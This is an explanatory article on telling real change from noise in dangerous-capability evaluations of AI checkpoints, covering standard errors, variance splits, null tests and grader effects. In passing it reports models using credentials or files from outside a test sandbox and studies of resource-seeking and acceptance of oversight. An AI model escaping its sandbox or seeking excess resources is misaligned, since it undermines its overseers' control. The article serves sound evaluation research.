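# Telling real change from noise in estimates of dangerous AI capabilities across checkpoints

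## What is being estimated, and at which checkpoints

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack unaided or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. The results matter because several developers have set capability thresholds at which they have said they will act, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting who may use the model.

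Most such tests share a simple form. Evaluators write a set of tasks, each with some way of checking whether the model has solved it, and let the model try each task one or more times. One try is a run, and the share of runs that succeed is an estimate of the model's success rate. (Developers also use slower kinds of evidence, such as trials that compare people working with the model to people working without it. Those are hard to repeat every few weeks, so long series of numbers come mostly from automated tasks.)

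A developer that repeats the test on a later version of the model will usually get a different number. A fall from 15 to 11 percent could mean that training has eroded the skill, that the later version scored lower by chance, or that someone changed the tools the model works with. A false alarm can delay a harmless model, and dismissing a real rise as noise can lead to the release of a dangerous one.

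### Several versions of one model

Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies along the way. Each saved copy is a checkpoint (some developers say "snapshot"), as is any version produced by a later update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document of test results released with the model in February, describes how the company tests checkpoints. Anthropic tested several checkpoints that had undergone broad safety training, several "helpful-only" checkpoints without safeguards or harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. For agentic evaluations, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, it sampled from each checkpoint multiple times.

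Helpful-only versions are useful because refusal and inability look the same in a score. A safety-trained model that could write a working exploit may decline to do so, which counts as a failure. If a model would succeed in 20 percent of runs but declines half of them at random, it scores 10 percent, and anyone who got around the refusals would have the full 20 percent. Outside testers need the same access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two sets of safeguards), external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and measures influence over simulated people.

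Testing during training also shows how an ability develops, which was Anthropic's stated reason for doing it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, states that the company generally bases its final determination on the release candidates and on "trends observed during training". A trend that arose by chance could therefore mislead the people making that determination.

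The last checkpoint isn't reliably the most capable one, so testing it alone can miss dangerous capabilities. Anthropic found that some Opus 4.6 checkpoints did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations and others on cyber or autonomy evaluations. A more recent case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the research organisation METR all tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). According to a description quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the version METR received "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Someone who tested only the released model would have underestimated the AI R&D capabilities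 of the models Anthropic had.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted every score that any checkpoint achieved, and many of the dangerous capability results it published come from the highest-scoring checkpoint. This rule is cautious for a safety decision, but it makes the published figures less suitable for tracking change. Tracking change requires comparing checkpoints of the same kind, and the best score for one model may come from a helpful-only checkpoint in mid-training while the best score for its successor comes from a release candidate.

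### Three quantities that share a name

People use "the probability of a dangerous capability" for at least three different things.

The simplest quantity to estimate is the **success rate**, the probability that a run succeeds for a given checkpoint on given tasks. For example, Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark consists of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3 percent. Evaluators can estimate a success rate more precisely by adding runs.

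The **crossing probability** is the probability, given the test results, that the model's true capability lies above the threshold. The model either has the capability or doesn't, so this probability reflects the evaluators' uncertainty. A high success rate can go with a low crossing probability if the threshold requires far more than the tasks do. This was roughly Anthropic's position on Opus 4.6 and AI research. The model's scores had reached about the level where benchmarks alone could no longer rule out a crossing, but the threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. None of the 16 staff members in Anthropic's survey thought the model could do that, and the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

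One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of the company's own research and development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits, the estimate was 2 or more, which is roughly a 32 percent probability that the threshold was crossed. Anthropic said it believed that using the model did not double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz objects that these figures cannot rule out a doubling, and he would treat the threshold as crossed.

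He is right that 32 in 100 does not rule out a crossing, but it doesn't show one either. How high the probability must be before a developer should act is a separate question, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The estimate and the threshold also concern slightly different quantities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the relevant quantity as a sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's own estimate was similar, at 1.9 times with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but it measures growth in an index of benchmark scores, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. If some of the speed-up has other causes, the probability of a doubling due to AI is lower than the refits suggest.

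Estimates of dangerous capabilities often include no number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. Some of this vagueness may be unavoidable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and more benchmark runs would not necessarily resolve that.

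The third quantity, a **forecast**, is the probability that some model will cross the threshold by a given date. It depends on the deadline, future training and the model's present state. Anthropic's policy combines this question with whether the threshold has already been crossed, since its research threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" a certain acceleration. According to thezvi, a day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in an update to its stock market filing that it had met this threshold. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore reports a forecast and should not be read as a crossing probability for Mythos 5.2.

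The forecast probability that a model will reach a given success rate can fall even while its success rate rises. Suppose that measurements are exact and a model succeeds in 10 percent of runs at the end of January. Forecasters expect the rate to rise by about two percentage points a month, which would bring it to 20 percent by the end of June, so they put the probability of reaching 20 percent by then near 50 percent. By the end of April, the rate has risen by only one point a month, to 13 percent. Two more months at that pace would bring it only to 15 percent, so a sensible forecast is now far below 50 percent, perhaps 10 percent. None of this drop is due to noise. The forecast fell because the model improved more slowly than forecasters had expected and less time remained.

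A language model can supply a crossing probability or a forecast in place of a human judge. For example, a developer can give it the test results and ask how likely a crossing is. This estimating model, which is separate from the model under test, can add variation of its own because it may answer the same question differently from one occasion to the next, even when the evidence has not changed.

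### An invented series, and the role of chance

In an invented example, a developer runs a suite of 50 tasks 4 times at each of six checkpoints, A to F, for 200 runs per checkpoint. The success rates are 12, 15, 11, 16, 21 and 24 percent, and the danger threshold is 20 percent. The fall from B to C might mean that training temporarily damaged the skill, and the rise from D to E took the score past the threshold, but either change could also be due to chance.

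A coin is the simplest model of luck. A fair coin's probability of heads is always 50 percent, yet 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads only about 8 percent of the time. The count lands between 45 and 55 about 73 percent of the time, and between 40 and 60 about 96 percent. Someone who got 46 heads in 100 tosses on Monday and 54 in another 100 on Tuesday would have no reason to think the coin had changed.

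The standard error puts a size on this variation. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. For a proportion it follows from a short calculation. Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $p$ be the probability of success, so that the average score is $p$. A success lies $1-p$ above that average and a failure lies $p$ below it. The average squared distance is therefore $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. Taking the mean of $n$ independent runs divides this by $n$, and a square root brings it back to the original units:

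$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 tosses of a fair coin this gives $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points. Four times as many tosses would only halve it. For a real checkpoint nobody knows $p$, so evaluators put the observed success rate in its place. At checkpoint A the result is $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88 / 200}$, about 2.3 points. The invented series then looks like this:

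| Checkpoint (invented) | Successes in 200 runs | Success rate | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 12% | 2.3 points | 7–17% |
| B | 30 | 15% | 2.5 points | 10–20% |
| C | 22 | 11% | 2.2 points | 7–15% |
| D | 32 | 16% | 2.6 points | 11–21% |
| E | 42 | 21% | 2.9 points | 15–27% |
| F | 48 | 24% | 3.0 points | 18–30% |

Checkpoint E scores only a third of a standard error above the threshold. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 18 percent would score 21 percent or more about one time in six. Scores at neighbouring checkpoints differ by 3 to 5 points, which is at most about two standard errors of a single score, and the difference between two scores includes the noise in both. The 12-point rise from A to F is much harder to explain by chance.

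These standard errors are a first approximation. The formula assumes 200 independent runs with the same chance of success, but there were 4 runs on each of 50 tasks, and some tasks are harder than others. The correct standard error is smaller for estimating the success rate on these 50 tasks alone, and may be much larger for estimating it on all tasks of the same kind.

Even so, the rough calculation is enough to tell whether some published differences are larger than chance would explain. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. (This measures behaviour more than capability, but the arithmetic is the same.) Help Net Security reports rates of 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. If each model went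 through about 1,800 scenarios once, the standard error at 3.1 percent is 0.4 percentage points. Chance could then easily explain the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not the far larger one between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1.

Counting the best score from any checkpoint also lets chance inflate the result. If six checkpoints each had a true success rate of 20 percent and were tested on 200 independent runs, the standard error of each score would be 2.8 points, and the highest of the six would average about 23.6 percent. This errs on the safe side for a developer that would rather overestimate a danger than miss it, but the score still overstates what any one checkpoint can do. Chance also affects Anthropic's finding that different Opus 4.6 checkpoints led in different domains. Some of this pattern would appear even among equally capable checkpoints, because different ones would lead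 by chance on different sets of tests. Sampling each checkpoint several times, as Anthropic did on the agentic tasks, makes these accidental leads smaller.

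## Measuring noise by repeating an evaluation

Evaluators can measure how noisy a checkpoint's score is by running the checkpoint on the same tasks K times. They change nothing between runs, including the harness (the software, tools, prompts and token budget through which the model attempts a task), the grader and the temperature (a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word). Each run starts without memory or stored answers from earlier runs. The evaluators keep every result in a grid with one row per task and one column per run.

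Overall scores alone give a much less precise estimate of noise than the grid does. Suppose the four runs of the invented checkpoint B scored 12, 14, 18 and 16 percent. The spread of only four scores is an unreliable estimate of how much scores usually vary between runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated 100 tasks with 5 runs each and a 50 percent chance of success on every run, then estimated the noise from the five overall scores and separately from the per-task results. The estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance, so its typical error was about 22 times as large.

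### Splitting the variance

The grid also lets evaluators separate two kinds of noise. Run noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same checkpoint on the same tasks. Task noise is the variation that comes from which tasks of a given kind were drawn for the suite. (Wang calls them "prediction noise" and "data noise".) Evaluators can't observe task noise by rerunning a fixed suite, but they can infer it from how much the tasks differ in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does this by treating the tasks as a random draw from a large, unseen population of tasks.

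Let $p_i$ be the checkpoint's probability of success on task $i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all $N$ tasks. If someone picks a task at random and lets the model try it once, the variance of the result is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, as for any score of 0 or 1. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{task variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{run variance}}$$

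This holds because the task variance equals the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, the run variance equals $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, and the averages of $p_i^2$ cancel when the two are added. If a model had a 15 percent chance of solving each task, all the variance would be run variance. If it always solved the same 15 percent of tasks and never solved the others, all the variance would be task variance, so repeated runs would give identical scores.

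The true $p_i$ are unknown, so evaluators work from the observed share of successes on each task, $q_i$, and its average $\bar q$. These estimates are equivalent to Wang's:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{K}{K-1}\,q_i(1-q_i) \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2 - \frac{R}{K}$$

$R$ is the estimated run variance. The raw figure is too small because the $K$ runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one, and the factor $K/(K-1)$ corrects for this. $T$ is the estimated task variance. The raw spread of the observed shares across tasks is too large because some of it is due to chance, and subtracting $R/K$ removes that part.

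These corrections matter a great deal when there are few runs, because adding tasks does not remove the bias. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 5 answers per problem from each of two models. Without the correction, the estimated task variance of the difference between the models was off by about 70 percent, even after resampling the problems to make a set of 2,000.

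For checkpoint B, suppose the 30 successes fell on the 50 tasks like this:

| Successes in 4 runs | Number of tasks (invented) | Estimated run variance of each such task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

Averaging the last column over all 50 tasks gives a run variance of about 0.063. The variance of the observed shares is 0.080, and subtracting a quarter of the run variance leaves a task variance of about 0.064. The run and task variances add up to 0.1275, which is 0.15 × 0.85. Because they are nearly equal, the calculations below use 0.06375 for each.

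An equal split is also a reasonable first guess when there is no grid to work from. Wang found that on many benchmarks, tasks' success probabilities roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$, which puts most tasks near 0 or near 1. Under that distribution, each part is exactly half the total. But Wang also found that very weak models usually have a single-peaked distribution, and success rates on dangerous capability tasks are often low, so a developer should measure the split on its own suite.

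### Three standard errors for one score

The standard error of checkpoint B's 15 percent depends on what the score is supposed to describe.

| What the 15 percent describes | Standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on these 50 tasks | $\sqrt{R/(NK)}$ | 1.8 points |
| Success on the wider class of tasks | $\sqrt{T/N + R/(NK)}$ | 4.0 points |
| Neither (all 200 runs treated as independent) | $\sqrt{(T+R)/(NK)}$ | 2.5 points |

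If only these 50 tasks matter, their difficulty is fixed and adds no noise. The only error then comes from the run variance, which is averaged over 200 runs. This could be right for a suite that lists every known vulnerability in one particular system. If the tasks are a sample from a wider class, a different sample might have been easier or harder. The task variance then adds error too, and the developer must divide it by 50, the number of tasks, however many times it ran each one.

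The 2.5-point figure comes from dividing both variances by 200, which would be correct for 200 different tasks with one run each. It is too large for the 50 tasks themselves, where the task variance should be left out, and too small for the wider class, where the task variance should be divided by 50. Miller warns against pooling answers in this way, since several answers to one question are not independent draws.

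The choice of standard error can change the conclusion. The 20 percent danger threshold is 5 points above checkpoint B's score. If only these tasks matter, that gap is 2.8 standard errors, and a true success rate of 20 percent would be hard to reconcile with the result. If the tasks represent a wider class, the gap is 1.25 standard errors, and a true rate of 20 percent is quite plausible. Thresholds usually concern an ability rather than a list of tasks, so the standard error of 4.0 points is normally the relevant one. About 80 percent of the variance behind it is task variance, which repeating the same tasks cannot reduce.

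Task noise is easy to overlook in a series of checkpoints because it doesn't make scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. All six checkpoints in the invented example are tested on the same 50 tasks. If these happen to be easier than most tasks of their kind, every checkpoint scores too high, but the curve looks just as smooth. Wang makes the same point about graphs of scores during training, which show run noise but not task noise. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that the scores would hold on a new set of tasks.

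### Tasks that come in groups

The calculation so far assumes that the tasks are independent. Real suites often contain groups of related tasks, such as five attacks on the same piece of software or one question in several languages. Because the five attacks all require knowledge of the same software, a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the others. The five attacks therefore provide less information than five unrelated tasks.

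Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Let $s_{ic}$ be the score of result $i$ in group (or cluster) $c$, let $\bar s$ be the overall average and let $n$ be the number of results. Up to a negligible correction,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i} (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The formula for the clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the overall average within each group, then squares each group's sum. If results in a group are unrelated, positive and negative deviations largely cancel, and the formula gives about the ordinary standard error. If they rise and fall together, the deviations cancel less and the standard error grows. If results within each group are identical, each group counts as one observation.

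The runs of a single task also form a cluster. Treating each of checkpoint B's 50 tasks as a cluster of 4 runs gives a standard error of 4.0 points, which matches the result from the variance split. Suppose the 50 tasks cover 10 pieces of software, with 5 tasks for each, and success shares on tasks for the same software have a correlation of 0.5. The developer should then cluster by software, which raises the standard error from 4.0 to about 6.9 points.

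Miller computed both ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Accounting for groups of related tasks therefore doesn't always change the standard error much, but it requires only a record of which tasks belong together.

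### How much agents vary from run to run

The most extensive measurements of run noise in agentic tasks come from software engineering. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check the model's fix. They tested three openly available models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

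Across ten runs of each of the 12 configurations, the gap between the highest and lowest score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. An agent run once before an update and once after it could therefore score 2 or 3 points higher without having improved.

These numbers fit the variance split well. The model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average. With an equal split, the run noise of one pass through 500 tasks should be about 1.5 points, which is what Bjarnason and colleagues observed. In five attempts, this configuration solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time, so the noise comes from the more than a third of tasks that gave mixed results. Run noise would be much larger on a small suite. For checkpoint B, one pass through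 the 50 tasks has a standard error of 3.6 points from run noise alone.

Bjarnason and colleagues found no sign that setting the temperature to 0 reduces noise between runs. At this setting, the model always picks the token (a word or piece of a word) to which it assigns the highest probability, so in theory every run should be the same. In practice, the runs still differed. The standard deviation was not smaller at temperature 0 in any configuration, and it was larger in some. The increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from only ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

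The variation persists because the computation is not exactly repeatable. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. That order changes with the hardware, how the work is divided between processors, and which other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Tools can add variation too, for instance when a command takes longer than usual.

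Once two runs differ by a token, each continues from a different text. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in a long attempt. In one pair of runs with another model at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. The model then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code more generally in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

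Lowering the temperature can also make estimates worse. DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the simpler of the two harnesses was 31.4 percent at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0, so a developer that used temperature 0 to get steadier numbers would have underestimated this model by about a third. Miller had advised against the practice on theoretical grounds. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The run variance vanishes, but the task variance, which repetition can't remove, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

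The measurements cover only three models and one kind of task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation because small differences have more room to grow, but they did not test this. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities increasingly use long tasks, so a developer has good reason to measure its own run noise rather than rely on the 1.5-point figure.

### Run noise and task noise in comparisons

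For a single score on a wider class of tasks, task noise can easily exceed run noise, as it does for checkpoint B. But Wang found that run noise is typically larger when two models are compared on the same questions.

The variance split explains why. On shared tasks, the difference between models A and B has a task variance of $T_A + T_B - 2\,\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)$, where the covariance measures how much the two models tend to do well on the same tasks. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels, but run noise is independent between the models, so the run variance of the difference is $R_A + R_B$. If each model's variance is split equally between task and run variance, any positive correlation between $p_A$ and $p_B$ makes the run variance of the difference larger than its task variance. With one run per task and a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two checkpoints of one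 model, it would be ten times as large.

Wang's evidence consists of results on individual questions for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models across many benchmarks. On MATH500, the task standard error between different finished models was typically less than half the run standard error. The contrast was greater for two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. On SWE-Bench-Verified, their task standard error was only about a sixth of the run standard error. (Wang's analysis of that case also averages over neighbouring checkpoints, which brings in some training noise.)

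The finding has limits that matter for dangerous capabilities. It holds best at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger than task noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All the data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang did not adjust for groups of related questions, which would raise the estimate of task noise. A new checkpoint may also have learned a skill that helps with only some tasks. The two checkpoints' scores on individual tasks would then be less correlated, so less of the task noise would cancel.

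Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who tracks checkpoints, because a developer that compares them task by task can reduce much of the noise in the measured change by running each task more times.

### Comparing a checkpoint with itself

A developer can check its whole procedure with a null test, in which it analyses two samples from the same checkpoint as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any difference the analysis finds is noise.

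Checkpoint B's four runs already allow a small null test, which compares the model with itself. The first two runs scored 12 and 14 percent, averaging 13, and the last two scored 18 and 16, averaging 17. The standard error of such a difference is 3.6 points, so this 4-point gap is unremarkable. With two full samples of 200 runs each, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points. This equals the faulty standard error above only because the variance splits equally. Even then, a gap of 4 points or more, as large as the fall from B to C, would occur in about one null test in nine.

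Wang warns against using the same set of runs on both sides of the formula for comparing two models. Chance variation in those runs then looks like agreement between the models, and the noise estimate comes out too small. The correct variance for the difference between two single runs is twice the run variance.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran null tests on a larger scale. The study measured tendencies, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, but the method applies directly to capabilities. Two small open models, in 40 combinations of fine-tuning and settings, answered every question twice. On the resource-seeking questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, matching the 5 percent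 expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 cases on questions about accepting human oversight and in none of 40 on harmful requests.

Two false alarms in 40 would be weak evidence alone, since a procedure with a false alarm rate of 10 percent could easily produce them. All three sets together give 3 in 120, which makes a 10 percent rate unlikely. The earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), from which Kaplan took the method, reports a single null test over 220 prompts, with a difference of −0.05 on the grader's scale and an interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The interval includes zero, which is reassuring, but one comparison cannot show how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

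Kaplan could trust these intervals partly because they account for related questions. Each question about resources or oversight came in six paraphrases, and Kaplan computed the intervals by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases. This serves the same purpose as Miller's clustered formula. Treating the paraphrases as independent would have made the intervals too narrow for any claim about questions in general.

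A null test can pass even when the evaluation is badly wrong. If the harness prevents the model from showing what it can do, or the grader wrongly fails correct answers, both samples' scores fall equally and the difference is still zero. The test also doesn't detect task noise, since both samples use the same tasks, and it can miss noise that arises over weeks. Kaplan found that scores of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between separate launches of the server that runs the model. That may be ordinary run noise, since two samples in the same session also differed by about 3 points. But a developer that tests checkpoints a month apart on different machines should also run the two samples of its null test a month apart on different machines.

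### Variation from graders and prompts

Repeating a test under identical conditions cannot show what would have happened under different but equally reasonable ones, such as differently worded instructions or another language model as the grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that the usual standard errors are too small because they leave out this variation. The first version of the paper put the shortfall at 40 to 60 percent, and a revised version puts it at 53 to 70 percent. Across both versions, confidence intervals that account for this variation would be 1.7 to 3.3 times as wide as the usual ones.

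These results come from particular applications and do not provide a general correction factor. One application is AILuminate, a benchmark of whether a model's responses are safe. Messing had three language models grade 141 responses from four models, eight times for each combination of five grading-prompt wordings and three temperatures. Most of the variance in the overall score came from the graders, with 43.8 percent due to the choice of graders and another 16.7 percent due to disagreement between graders about particular responses. Prompt wording by itself and variation between repeated gradings each contributed less than 0.5 percent.

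More data cannot fix such an error. Adding tasks narrows the ordinary interval, but if the grader is lenient, the interval narrows around that grader's score instead of the correct one. Messing showed this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. With 100 comparisons, 95 percent intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained the correct value about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it less than 80 percent of the time.

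Kaplan's results are compatible with this, even though the grader there accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability. Kaplan measured only how often one grader changed its verdict on a second reading, and 98.5 percent of 600 verdicts stayed the same. Messing also measured the effect of switching to a different grader, which can change the verdicts even when each grader is consistent, because one may be stricter than another.

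A constant bias of this sort has little effect on comparisons between checkpoints if the same grader marks them all, because it largely cancels in the difference, but the full bias remains when a score is compared with a threshold. Many tests of dangerous capabilities avoid the problem because a program checks the result, for example whether an attack obtained a secret file. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and hence no grader, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the correct value 91 to 93 percent of the time, which suggests that a much smaller failure remains without a grader.

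Results of agentic tests also vary with the harness. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, made by 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals, like the 1.8 points for checkpoint B, reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they clearly separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs. Messing advises treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty, and notes OpenAI's own warning that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

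Keeping the harness fixed does not remove all of this, because some harnesses suit some models better than others. Messing estimates the standard deviation of this effect at 3.5 points. That estimate comes from different models, and two checkpoints of one model probably respond to a harness more similarly. But if developers train a model to use the tools in their own harness, part of a rise in the score may reflect familiarity with those tools, and repeating the evaluation would not reveal this.

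## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

A developer that knows how noisy its evaluation is can work out, before testing the next checkpoint, how large a change must be for the test to detect it reliably. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. The minimum detectable change is the smallest real change that the test can detect with a chosen power, usually 80 percent.

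Evaluators conventionally call a difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces so large a difference in only 5 percent of comparisons. If the model has really changed, the observed differences scatter around the true change, and 80 percent of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The test has 80 percent power when that point sits exactly at the 1.96 limit:

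$$\text{minimum detectable change} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE}_{\text{difference}} \approx 2.8 \times \text{SE}_{\text{difference}}$$

In the invented series, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.5 points on the 50 fixed tasks, going by checkpoint B's run variance, so the minimum detectable change is about 7 points. Running each task 16 times instead of 4 would halve it to 3.5. (The approximation fails when successes are very rare.)

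Scores at neighbouring checkpoints differ by only 3 to 5 points. If those were the true changes, the test would detect a 3-point change about 22 percent of the time and a 5-point change about half the time. A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that the model stayed the same. Low power also distorts the estimated size of the changes that the test detects. An observed rise must reach about 5 points to be significant, so when the test detects a true rise of 3 points, it overstates the rise by about two thirds or more.

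Power of 80 percent is only a convention, and it means missing one real change in five. A developer that fears a missed rise more than a false alarm might want 95 percent. That takes 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.8, which raises the minimum detectable change here from 7 to 9 points.

### More runs or more tasks

For tasks that represent a wider class, Miller gives a fuller version of the formula. With $N$ tasks, $K$ runs per task and run variances $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the two checkpoints,

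$$\text{minimum detectable change} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{D + R_A/K + R_B/K}{N}}$$

where $D$ is the task variance of the difference, which measures how much the true change varies from task to task. Extra runs shrink only the two run terms, while extra tasks shrink everything. If only the tasks in the suite matter, $D$ drops out and the result depends on the total number of runs, however the developer divides them.

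The table applies this to the invented suite, assuming that both checkpoints have B's variances and that their success probabilities on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.9.

| Design (invented) | Runs per checkpoint | Minimum detectable change, these tasks | Minimum detectable change, wider class | Standard error of one score, wider class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 4 runs each | 200 | 7.1 points | 8.4 points | 4.0 points |
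| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 7.1 points | 7.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 tasks, 16 runs each | 800 | 3.5 points | 5.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 200 tasks, 4 runs each | 800 | 3.5 points | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |

Quadrupling the runs on the same 50 tasks helps a good deal when comparing checkpoints, but it barely improves a comparison with the danger threshold, because that comparison depends on the standard error of a single score. Even when comparing checkpoints, no number of runs on these 50 tasks could bring the minimum detectable change on the wider class of tasks below 4.5 points. To detect a 5-point change, the developer could run the 50 tasks 40 times each, for 2,000 runs per checkpoint, or run 140 tasks 4 times each, for 560.

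Miller's own example is less favourable because it assumes a correlation of only 0.5. With 198 questions, going from 1 run per question to 10 lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using the same 1,980 runs on 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2 points.

New tasks cost money, though, and an expert can spend days writing a good agentic one. Let $c$ be the cost of writing one task divided by the cost of running it once at every planned checkpoint. For comparing checkpoints on a fixed budget, the number of runs per task that minimises the variance is $K = \sqrt{c\,(R_A+R_B)/D}$. If $c$ is 10, the invented suite should have about 10 runs per task. For estimating a single score, the formula becomes $\sqrt{c\,R/T}$, which gives only about 3. A developer that wants to track change and also judge distance from a threshold has to choose a number between the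 two.

If an evaluation already has plenty of tasks, the formulas favour one run of each. Evaluators can still compute a standard error for the wider class of tasks from the spread of results across tasks. But they can't tell how precisely they have measured the success rate on these particular tasks, because a single run of each doesn't show how much results vary between runs of the same task. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every task once and a random subset twice. In a test on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, 1,100 runs covered 880 tasks once and repeated 220 of them. The resulting confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from sampling runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent. The gain is largest when repeated runs mostly agree. The method's guarantee holds only if evaluators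 choose which tasks to repeat before they see any results.

### Adding tasks that are not copies

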